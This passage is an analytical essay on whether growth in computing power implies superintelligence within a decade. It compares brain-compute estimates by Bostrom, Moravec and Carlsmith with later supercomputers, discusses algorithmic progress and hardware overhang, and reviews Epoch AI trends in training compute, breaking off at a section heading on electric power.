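# Whether growth in computing power implies superintelligence within a decade, and how algorithmic progress complicates the answer

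## The argument from computing power and its assumptions

The argument from computing power is a way of forecasting when machines will match, and then far exceed, human intelligence. The brain does a certain amount of computing, and computers get faster at a fairly regular rate, so one can work out roughly when computers will match the brain. Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) should appear at about that time, with superhuman AI soon after. The AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge published versions of the argument in the 1980s and 1990s. The argument is appealing because hardware follows trends that anyone can plot. Most of its problems arise because nobody knows how to predict when new ideas will arrive.

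In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He meant this to cover wisdom and dealing with other people as well as creative work in science. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it excels at only one thing. Bostrom also excluded the scientific community, because it is not an intellect and does many things, such as holding a conversation, worse than a single person. He left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious and what it would run on. Human-level AI is a lower standard, met by AI that can do the intellectual work a capable human can do across nearly all fields.

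### Four premises

Carl Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, put the usual argument in two steps. Hardware more powerful than the brain will become cheap within several decades, and once it is cheap, somebody will probably write the software for human-level AI within two decades more. They did not endorse this; they set it out in order to examine it. Stretched to cover superintelligence, and with its starting assumption made explicit, the argument has four premises:

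1. Some finite amount of computing power is enough for human-level AI.
2. That amount will be available by a certain date.
3. Adequate algorithms will exist by then.
4. Superintelligence follows soon after human level.

Therefore, superintelligence will arrive soon after that date.

These are the threshold, supply, algorithm and succession premises. Together they entail the conclusion, but modest doubts about each one compound. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41% (0.8⁴). The conclusion is at least that likely, since superintelligence might still arrive another way if a premise failed.

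Support for the threshold premise usually comes from an argument about the brain. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) presented it as an "emulation argument", which holds that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would be a human-level AI. Some philosophers deny that a computer can simulate the brain. Others accept that it can but deny that the simulation would have a mind, an objection Chalmers set aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. Even if the threshold is finite, predicting when computers will reach it requires a numerical estimate, such as the one Bostrom made in 1997 from counts of neurons and their connections.

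The word "available" makes the supply premise ambiguous. Bostrom's dates were for the world's best supercomputers, and he allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers would have machines of that size to experiment on. Shulman and Sandberg's version refers to inexpensive hardware, which would come later still.

Most critics attack the premise about algorithms. Chalmers thought that software was the biggest bottleneck and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide to dates. Proponents concede much of this, though their concession is less often noticed. Bostrom wrote that superintelligence needs software as well as hardware, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in an essay for the website Edge, called sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". Both expected brain research to supply the missing methods. The two sides still disagree about how long the software will take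 and whether hardware can shorten the wait.

The succession premise goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work would design better machines than people can. Bostrom added that AIs could copy skills from one another without repeating the training, and that investment would surge once AI reached human level. A human-level AI on faster chips would also think faster, which he called weak superintelligence. But speed alone does not obviously meet his definition of superintelligence, and Chalmers explicitly refused to count it as greater intelligence, so the succession premise also requires more than faster chips.

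### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

People in the field call computing power "compute". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, use the word for the chips, software and buildings that AI requires, and note that others use it for a measured quantity of calculation. The argument depends on the quantity, so compute here means the amount of computation available or used. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI work, does around 10^15 FLOP/s, or roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP over a year.

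Mixing up total compute and computing speed causes confusion because an AI system uses compute in two ways. During training, the system works through examples and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Training compute is the total FLOP this takes. During inference, the trained system answers questions or does tasks, and each use takes more compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research institute Epoch AI, treats training as a fixed cost, like research, because anyone who has the weights can copy them without repeating the training. Inference is a running cost. Training and inference compute can partly substitute for each other, within limits. For example, a smaller model that runs longer on a problem can sometimes match a larger one.

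A comparison with the brain gives an estimate of the computing speed, in FLOP/s, needed to *run* something like a human mind, but not of the total computation, in FLOP, needed to *train* it. The threshold premise could be true of both quantities at very different values, so a date calculated for one does not apply to the other.

An algorithm is a set of instructions for processing data, and in AI the term covers both the design of the network and the procedure that trains it. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods that gives the same performance for less compute, or that achieves what older methods could not achieve with any amount of compute. The compute-equivalent gain measures savings in compute as the factor by which an older method's compute would have to increase to match the newer method. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain.

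Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, then trains its next model with three times the compute and algorithms that are twice as efficient. The second model is trained with six times the effective compute, so it should perform about as well as one trained with the old algorithms on 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

*GATE* applies the same accounting to cost. If a dollar of hardware provides H FLOP a year, and each FLOP is worth S effective FLOP, then one effective FLOP a year costs 1/(H × S) dollars. Doubling either factor halves the price, but a better algorithm increases the effective FLOP from every machine already installed, while a better chip helps only those who buy it.

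Effective compute is a convenient single number, but as *GATE* acknowledges in its list of limitations, it does not distinguish methods that reduce the compute needed for a known task from methods that make a new task possible. It also ignores that an improvement may help more at one scale than at another.

The amount of compute in the threshold premise, the amount that is enough for human-level AI, always depends on the algorithm, so algorithmic progress changes it. An algorithm twice as efficient needs half the compute, and a hopeless one may need more than the universe could supply. The brain, if it is a machine, shows that some method works with a finite amount of compute, but not that anyone knows that method, or that known methods would reach human-level AI with any amount of compute.

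"Compute alone is enough" and "compute is the main driver" are different claims. The first is that existing algorithms would reach human level on a large enough machine. If that is right, the algorithm premise is already satisfied and only the supply of hardware remains in question. The second is a historical claim that most of the improvement in AI so far has come from using more compute. It could be true while the first is false. Even if bigger machines produced nine tenths of past gains, current systems might lack some ability essential to human-level work at any size. The computer scientist Richard Sutton wrote in 2019 that general methods which exploit computation win in the long run, by a wide margin. People sometimes quote him as if he had said that compute suffices, but his claim is about which methods to look for, and researchers still have to find them.

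### Three ways for algorithms to be independent of hardware

The objection that algorithms are independent of hardware covers at least three claims, which bear on different premises of the argument and do not all shift the predicted date of superintelligence in the same direction.

One objection to the argument from computing power is that hardware does not supply the algorithm. A faster computer can run a given program faster, but someone still has to work out what program to write. This is hard to dispute. It counts against the algorithm premise and generally pushes superintelligence later, since the hardware may be available years before the method is found. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg's summary of a talk with Shulman, suggests that the wait could be long if AI depends on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence. Extra people would then help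 little, and 10,000 researchers in one year probably could not do what 1,000 do in ten.

If hardware keeps improving while the algorithms for human-level AI are still missing, the result is a hardware overhang, in which there is already enough hardware to run such an AI. Whoever then found the algorithms could immediately run many copies, or faster and larger versions. A long wait therefore weakens the algorithm premise and strengthens the succession premise, and Shulman and Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a superintelligence that arrives both late and gradually. If human-level AI arrived early, they argued, the first one would use nearly all the hardware its makers could afford, leaving little for copies. This contrast seems less sharp for systems that learn by training, because the hardware used for training can run copies once training ends.

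If algorithmic insights don't depend on hardware, superintelligence could arrive later or earlier than a date estimated from the brain's computing power. Such an estimate assumes roughly the brain's efficiency, but the insights could come early and require far less compute.

The phrase can also mean that an algorithm, once discovered, gives the same benefit on any machine. If the claim holds, the compute-equivalent gain is a fixed number, and a trick that doubles efficiency on a small computer also doubles it in the largest data centre. Each such discovery would then reduce the compute that human-level AI requires. This challenges the argument's premise about supply, and a forecast that holds the requirement fixed and is based only on hardware growth would predict superintelligence too late.

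*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calls innovations that break this rule "scale-dependent". If the laboratory with three times the compute has a new algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10^25 FLOP but quadruples it at 3 × 10^25, its new model has twelve times the effective compute of the old one, rather than the six times given by the simple calculation. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress would then be a result of the larger machine, and it would stop if machines stopped getting larger. Gains can also shrink with scale, in which case small experiments lead researchers to overestimate the gains at larger scales.

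The boldest claim is that research would go on at the same pace if hardware stopped growing. Moravec (1998) argued the opposite in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, writing that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. On that view, a stall in hardware would delay superintelligence both by limiting compute and by stopping the methods from improving. If research does not need growing hardware, the argument can do without the supply premise, because the amount of compute required would keep falling until existing machines were sufficient.

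The independence of algorithms from hardware, which sceptics cite as a reason to expect delay, could also bring superintelligence early, and this bears on the succession premise. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and improve the software, with each generation building a better one on existing hardware. This "software intelligence explosion" could be especially quick because it wouldn't have to wait for new chip factories.

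These claims are easy to confuse, and an argument that substitutes one for another is invalid. A method might double efficiency on every machine yet take a hundred expensive training runs to discover, while another might be worked out with pencil and paper but help only in a huge data centre. A person can also consistently believe that hardware alone never produces an algorithm and that researchers with more hardware find algorithms faster because they can test more ideas.

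### What "within a decade" demands

A decade from December 2026 runs to the end of 2036. The classic versions of the argument used much looser dates. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, and he thought it a virtue that this made his conclusion conservative. Shulman and Sandberg's two-step version ends with human-level AI before 2060. Bostrom wrote in a 2008 postscript that he had outlined only a case *for* superintelligence by 2033, and that he put the probability below one half.

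The argument's allowances for delay matter when the deadline is only a decade away. In Shulman and Sandberg's version, software can trail cheap hardware by up to two decades. Human-level AI would then be assured by 2036 only if the hardware was cheap by 2016, and even that leaves no time for the step to superintelligence. To meet the deadline, "soon" in the succession premise has to mean within a few years. If the step to superintelligence takes three years, the first human-level system must exist by the end of 2033.

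The argument also depends on whether people go ahead with developing superintelligence. Chalmers qualified every premise with "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. A five-year pause would hardly matter to his conclusion over centuries, but it would take up half of a ten-year forecast.

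## Estimates of the brain's computing power, and what followed when machines reached them

In the late 1990s, Bostrom and Moravec each published an estimate of the brain's computing power. Their figures differ by a factor of a thousand, mainly because they assumed different ways of imitating a brain. The fastest supercomputers passed the lower figure in 2005 and the higher one in 2018. Human-level AI did not appear either time, and how much this weakens the argument that growth in computing power leads to superintelligence depends on why it didn't appear.

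### Two calculations

Bostrom multiplied four rough numbers. A human brain has about 10^11 nerve cells, or neurons, and each neuron has about 5 × 10^3 synapses, the connections that carry signals to other neurons. Signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second, and each signal carries about 5 bits of information.

10^11 × (5 × 10^3) × 10^2 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

The product is strictly a number of bits per second, but Bostrom treated each bit as one operation and rounded the result to 10^17 operations a second. He doubted that the true figure was much higher and thought it might be much lower, because the brain seems to contain a lot of redundancy, with large groups of neurons often having to fire together before a signal stands out from the noise. He also considered the objection that a neuron's response can depend on exactly when its inputs arrive, and that simulating this in steps of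 one millisecond would take ten times as much computing. He kept his figure because he suspected that his other numbers were too high. Also, when computers double in speed every year or so, a tenfold error moves the date by only three to five years.

Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the thin layer of tissue at the back of the eye, rather than on a count of synapses, because engineers could already program a computer to do the retina's job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so replacing a retina would take 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 10^14 instructions a second.

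Moravec supported his estimate with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of a general computer running about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, which comes from dividing Deep Blue's speed by his figure for the brain. An estimate ten times higher would have passed the same test with a fraction of one three-hundredth, so the match adds little support for his figure.

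### Why one brain has several requirements

Moravec's figure works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His estimate assumes a program that reproduces the combined behaviour of a group of about 1,000 neurons without simulating each one. Bostrom's higher figure assumes a program that simulates every neuron. Both estimates are for the same brain and the same behaviour, so the thousandfold difference comes from the algorithm.

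In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom added a third figure of about 2 × 10^19 operations a second. This is the computing power needed to simulate a whole brain in real time in the much finer biological detail planned by the Blue Brain project, a Swiss collaboration with IBM. The requirements in his paper differ by up to a factor of 200,000, and each is reasonable for the method it assumes. In AI training terms, simulating groups of 1,000 neurons instead of individual neurons would be a compute-equivalent gain of about 1,000.

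It also matters which method comes first. Bostrom pointed out that engineers might be unable to write the more efficient program until they had a complete simulated brain to study. If so, the first human-level AI would need a machine with 10^17 operations a second. A machine with 10^14 would be enough only for later systems, so the lower figure couldn't be used to predict when the first one would arrive.

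### From operations to dates

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Bostrom assumed that this speed would double every 12 or 18 months, so it would reach the lower estimate of the brain's computing power between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. (The later dates fit the unrounded higher estimate of 2.5 × 10^17, about 17 doublings beyond the 1997 machine.) The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand, but this shifts the forecast by only 11 to 16 years. That tolerance for error is a large part of the method's appeal, but a shift of that size makes the method much less useful for a question about a single decade.

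Bostrom relied on neuroscience for the software. He guessed that researchers would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them by about 2012. He called this "a wild guess", but he had evidence for it. Much of the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems to start out as general-purpose tissue that experience then specialises. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets, that area became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If experience produces most of the specialisation, researchers need to discover only the brain's initial layout and its learning rules, of which Bostrom thought there might be as few as two or three.

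He was less hopeful about backpropagation, a method that trains an artificial neural network by working backwards from its errors to adjust the connections. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. Developers now use it to train the largest AI models. AI software advanced mostly through this method, without the account of the brain's learning rules that he was waiting for.

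Moravec's schedule was different because it depended on price, which people who test his forecast against supercomputers often miss. He expected supercomputers to be more than powerful enough for human-level AI within a decade, but he did not expect anyone to use them for it, because a machine costing tens of millions of dollars was too valuable to use for imitating one person. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

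### Carlsmith's review

Both calculations rest on one person's choice of method. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares several methods. Joseph Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, wrote it for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He warned that these experts were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low figures. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. His shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count may show that 100,000 bricks are enough for a bridge there, but not that 50,000 are too few.

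His estimates for the whole brain cover a wide range:

| Method | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Count signals between neurons, then add the cost of modelling the neurons and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scale up Moravec's retina figure | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Scale up neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Compare image-recognition networks with the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
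| Apply a physical limit on energy use | at most about 7 × 10^21 |

Carlsmith gave most weight to the first method, an updated version of Bostrom's. The largest change is in how often neurons fire, which Bostrom put at 100 times a second, while Carlsmith found 0.1 to 1 more plausible. Using Carlsmith's rates lowers Bostrom's estimate from 2.5 × 10^17 to between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15. Carlsmith then allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, so that the top of his range covers more complicated models of a neuron.

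The retina turned out to be a less reliable guide than Moravec had supposed. Besides detecting edges and movement, it anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light, for example. The factor for scaling up from retina to brain is also uncertain. Moravec compared their sizes, but comparing their neurons, synapses or energy use could give any factor from 10^3 to 10^6. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately use far more computing than Moravec allowed, although Carlsmith suspected that much of it was unnecessary.

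The energy limit comes from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. This limits how many ordinary FLOP/s a computer could do on the brain's 20 watts. Carlsmith did not treat that number as a strict ceiling on the computing power a digital replacement might need, because the brain may not work by anything resembling FLOP.

He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that the task needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. Machines have now passed both figures, which are a factor of a million, or about 20 doublings, apart. If machines had only just reached 10^15 and doubled in speed every year, even this careful review would leave the date when they had enough computing power uncertain by about two decades.

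### When the machines arrived

In March 2005 the head of the US nuclear weapons agency announced that its BlueGene/L computer had reached 135.3 trillion FLOP/s (*NNSA/LLNL supercomputer breaks computing record*, 2005). That took the fastest supercomputer past 10^14 FLOP/s, early in Bostrom's range of 2004 to 2008. BlueGene/L was still the only machine above 100 trillion FLOP/s that November, according to *Highlights* (2005) from TOP500, which ranks supercomputers.

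Supercomputers reached 10^17 in 2016 by theoretical peak and in 2018 by measured performance. China's Sunway TaihuLight had a theoretical peak of 1.25 × 10^17 in June 2016 but achieved 9.3 × 10^16 on the standard test, according to SC Blog (2016). Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, reached 1.223 × 10^17 on the same test, according to TOP500's *June 2018* (2018). Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which Carlsmith listed in 2020 at about 4 × 10^17, soon passed Bostrom's unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17. All these dates lie inside Bostrom's range of 2015 to 2024. His hardware forecast did well, especially since he had said that the trend deserved little trust beyond 15 years.

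By June 2026 the fastest listed supercomputer, LineShine in Shenzhen, had reached 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s, according to TOP500 (2026). Supercomputer rankings measure speed using 64-bit numbers, but AI systems can often use much shorter, less precise numbers, which allow AI chips to reach far higher speeds. *Largest AI Data Center*, which describes a dataset from Epoch AI, lists the Nvidia H100's maximum speed as 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimated that Meta's Prometheus data centre, the largest site it had observed by the end of May 2026, was equivalent to 760,000 of these chips. Multiplying the two figures gives about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

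| Machine | FLOP/s | Multiple of 10^14 | Multiple of 10^15 | Multiple of 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueGene/L, March 2005 | 1.35 × 10^14 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| Summit, June 2018 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 1,200 | 120 | 1.2 |
| LineShine, June 2026 | 2.2 × 10^18 | 22,000 | 2,200 | 22 |
| One H100 chip (8-bit) | 2.0 × 10^15 | 20 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Prometheus, May 2026 (8-bit) | 1.5 × 10^21 | 15 million | 1.5 million | 15,000 |

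The last two rows give maximum speeds, which real programs rarely reach, and are not strictly comparable with the supercomputer figures above them. Owners also divide large sites among many jobs, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) points out. Still, one chip now exceeds Moravec's estimate for a whole brain, and one site exceeds the level that Carlsmith thought very unlikely to be necessary.

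A single chip may be fast enough to run something like a human mind but have too little memory to store it. Moravec estimated the brain's memory at about 10^14 bytes, one for each synapse. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing that much would take more than 1,000 of them.

### What the missing AI refutes

In October 2005 Bostrom noted that a supercomputer had exceeded Moravec's estimate and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Human-level AI did not arrive with the Summit supercomputer in 2018 either. If either estimate of the brain's computing power is about right, the simplest form of the argument, that human-level AI appears as soon as a fast enough machine exists, is wrong.

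A defender can reply that the estimates were too low, but this reply is much weaker now that the largest AI sites have passed every figure in Bostrom's paper and nearly all of Carlsmith's range. It was fair in 2005, when the Blue Brain figure was still five orders of magnitude away. Anyone who still thinks computers are too slow to *run* a human-level mind has to believe that the brain does far more computing than these methods suggest, or that digital machines are very poor at imitating it.

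Another reply is that the best machines were not used for AI research. BlueGene/L was used for nuclear weapons work, and Moravec had argued that AI researchers had long worked with very little computing power. Between 1960 and 1990 general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold, yet the typical AI program still ran on a machine doing about a million instructions a second, because funding shrank and was split among more groups. After 1990 the computing power available to each program doubled yearly, and machines began to read text and recognise speech.

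The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on Moravec's paper, asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one. He wanted evidence of what the best had been if that was what mattered, and pointed out that otherwise funders could have sped up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. Moravec answered that giving all the equipment to 1% of the sites would have multiplied each one's computing power by 100, equal to about seven years of progress, though he expected the political fallout to destroy most of the funding. Hanson also objected that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because those areas depended on computer speed. Those researchers believed that their problems were hard because programs lacked knowledge, and that faster machines would not supply it. Moravec thought they were mistaken, but his examples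 cannot show that, since they come from areas where both sides agreed that speed mattered.

The point about access no longer applies, whatever its merits for the 1990s. If today's AI systems still fall short of human level, it is not because AI laboratories lack fast machines. By Carlsmith's figures, an Nvidia V100 chip in 2020 cost about $10,000 and supplied about 10^14 FLOP/s, so a thousand of them would have supplied about 10^17 FLOP/s for about $10 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres alone now have the computing power of about 1.7 million H100 chips.

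A stricter test than access to brain-level computing power is whether it costs no more than a human worker. In *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimated a 30% chance that hardware meeting this test already existed. The group reasoned that if hardware matters much more than software, human-level AI should arrive at about the same time as human-level hardware, so the absence of human-level AI is some evidence that software matters too. This evidence was slight when the chance was 30%, but it was stronger by 2020, when the V100 offered about 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, within the range that AI Impacts had treated as human-level.

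The best reply is that training a mind takes much more computation than running one, and the famous estimates cover only the running. Carlsmith cited an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. A computer barely fast enough to run a human-like system in real time would need 20 years to give it 20 years of experience, and that assumes its builders got everything right on the first attempt. Existing methods also learn from far more examples than a person does. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from DeepMind, trained on about 5 million games.

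Moravec partly anticipated this. He expected factories to train robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers, then copy the results into each robot. Applied to his estimate of 10^14 operations a second for the brain, that ratio implies a training computer capable of about 10^17. Copying also undermines his reason for thinking that nobody would use a supercomputer for human-level AI, because the owner would get a trained system that could run on any number of cheaper machines rather than a single artificial person.

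So the dates 2005 and 2018 do not show whether there was enough compute to *create* human-level AI. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his work to estimate the compute needed for training. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects brain-based dates altogether because he thinks AI will use computation too differently from brains.

### Necessary, or sufficient after a delay

The failure of human-level AI to appear in 2005 is no evidence against the claim that powerful hardware is *necessary*. If machines were fast enough by then, it shows that speed alone is not sufficient, but slower machines might still have had no chance. The history of neural networks gives the claim some support. Dettmers (2015), an AI researcher, wrote that solid ideas from the 1990s were unworkable on the slow computers of the time, and that progress was rapid once researchers ran them on graphics chips. But this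 shows only that those methods needed fast hardware, and another method might not.

The claim that sufficient hardware leads to human-level AI *after a delay* could also still be true, if the delay is long enough. Bostrom allowed ten years for AI researchers to get the best machines. With Moravec's lower figure, that period ended in about 2015, without human-level AI. With Bostrom's higher figure, it ends in 2028, ten years after Summit. Dettmers reported that Kurzweil expected brain-like computing power by 2020 and human-like AI by 2030, since programmers could develop the software only once they had fast machines. Neither 2028 nor 2030 has arrived yet.

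Both fall within the decade to 2036, so any claim of a fixed delay will soon be tested. Its defenders can lengthen the delay when a date passes, but a delay with no stated length is compatible with any history, so it cannot support a forecast of superintelligence within ten years.

### Why a late algorithm could arrive abruptly

If the missing ingredient is an algorithm, a hardware overhang has built up since 2005. Its size is the available computing power divided by what the algorithm would need.

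Suppose somebody had discovered an algorithm for human-level AI in 2005 that needed Moravec's 10^14 FLOP/s. BlueGene/L, which nuclear weapons scientists were using, could have run one copy, and no other supercomputer then in the rankings was fast enough to run a second. More copies, or a faster one, would have had to wait for new hardware, giving everybody else several years to react. If somebody discovered the same algorithm today, a single data centre would have the raw speed to run 15 million copies, or a smaller number that think faster than people. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 it could run 1.5 million copies, and at Bostrom's 10^17 it could still run 15,000. The same discovery would be far more abrupt today because so much more hardware has accumulated.

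The overhang can exist even when computers are fully used. AI companies already use these sites heavily, but an owner who found a better algorithm could run it on the same chips in place of the old programs. If present methods needed 10^21 FLOP/s for work that a brain-like method could do with 10^15, a fully occupied data centre would have a millionfold overhang.

Memory limits could greatly reduce these numbers. If every copy needed its own 10^14 bytes, a site with 760,000 H100s could store about 600 minds, not 1.5 million. Copies of a current AI model can share one set of weights, which saves most of that memory, but copies that each kept learning from their own experience would gradually need separate weights.

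Training could also slow things down, because a new learning method would take time to produce a trained mind, and how long depends on how efficiently the method learns. Twenty years of experience at 10^15 FLOP/s comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which a site like Prometheus could in principle supply in seven minutes. A method that needed a million times as much computation would occupy the whole site for about 13 years.

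All of this assumes that researchers discover the algorithm all at once. If they instead improve their methods a little each year, the amount of compute that human-level AI requires falls steadily until the largest available machine can supply it. That would leave little overhang to exploit, and copies would become cheaper over years rather than overnight.

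## How fast computing power is growing and what could slow it

Training a mind takes far more computation than running one, so the supply premise depends mainly on how fast the largest training runs grow. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used for the most notable AI models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. Compute for the largest language models has grown faster, by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (updated November 2026). That means it doubles about every five months. Bostrom assumed a doubling time of 12 to 18 months for supercomputers.

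The recent part of this trend is uncertain because companies disclose less than they used to. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) reports having limited data after early 2025 on closed frontier models, whose weights companies keep private. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. There seems to be no public estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026. If the trend held, the largest run by December 2026 would be about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Colossus 2 in Memphis, now the largest known data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips and could do that much computation in two months at a third of its maximum speed. Such a run was therefore possible, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone did it.

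Nearly all published figures on AI compute come from Epoch AI. Figures that agree are often based on the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Spending, price and time

The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. They charged each run only for the part of the hardware's working life that it used. Epoch AI now estimates that the cost is growing by a factor of 3.5 a year.

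Computation per dollar has grown much more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The estimate uses manufacturers' stated maximum speeds. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Multiplying the two rates gives 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2, close to the measured growth in training compute, although the rates cover different periods.

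The length of training runs has also grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The spending figure already includes this growth, because a run that lasts twice as long on the same chips costs twice as much. Spending per month of training has therefore grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year (3.5 ÷ 1.4).

Counting chips instead of dollars gives a similar result. Epoch AI found that since 2018, the number of chips in a large training run has grown by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in computing power.

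Moravec based his schedule on the falling price of computation, which seemed likely to continue whatever anyone thought of AI. Most of the recent growth in computing power comes instead from companies choosing to spend more, so it would slow if they stopped increasing their spending.

### Growth rates that are easy to confuse

Reports of how fast "AI compute" is growing can refer to quite different things:

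| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 5× | since 2020 |
| Computing power of the largest single site | 3.3× | since August 2024 |
| World stock of AI computing power | about 3× | 2025 |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
| Capacity for running AI agents | 4.6× | one year, reported November 2026 |

The figure for the largest site comes from Epoch AI's finding that the record doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3 times a year. The planned sites may not keep up. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, and going from 1.5 million to 3.7 million in 14 months is growth of only about 2.2 times a year, though another site could still surpass Hyperion.

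Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents, AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power measured in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. The two can differ because memory speed, rather than arithmetic, often limits a running model. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's weights and a stored record of the text so far from memory. For Kimi K2.6, an openly available model, the weights alone take up 500 gigabytes. Memory speed matters more for agents because they work with especially long texts.

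Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second from such a model if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000. A new chip with faster memory can therefore add a lot of capacity for agents even if it is not much faster at arithmetic.

The 4.6 figure is a poor guide to how large a training run can be, but it has some relevance to training because developers increasingly train on text generated by models.

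### Why training runs cannot outgrow the stock for long

Suppose a training run uses 1% of the world's AI chips. If the computation per run grows 5-fold each year and the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, the share used by a run doubles every year and reaches 100% after log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 years. This is an illustration with round numbers, not a forecast, and it assumes that runs stay the same length. If runs became 1.4 times longer each year, the number of chips in use could grow more slowly, and the share would take about 13 years to reach 100%.

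In practice the limit comes sooner, because no company can use all the world's AI chips for one training run. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that a frontier training run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI had between 10% and 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Companies need chips for experiments and for serving customers too, and Epoch AI found that AI's power demand is split roughly equally among those two uses and training. If a company with 15% of the stock put a third of its chips into a single run, the run would use 5% of the stock, only twice the 2.5% share.

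Training runs can keep growing faster than the world's stock of AI compute only if the leading companies hold a growing share of it. They have room to expand, since the five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half of the stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and that their compute quadruples each year while the world's stock triples. Their share would then double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production allows.

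### Electric power

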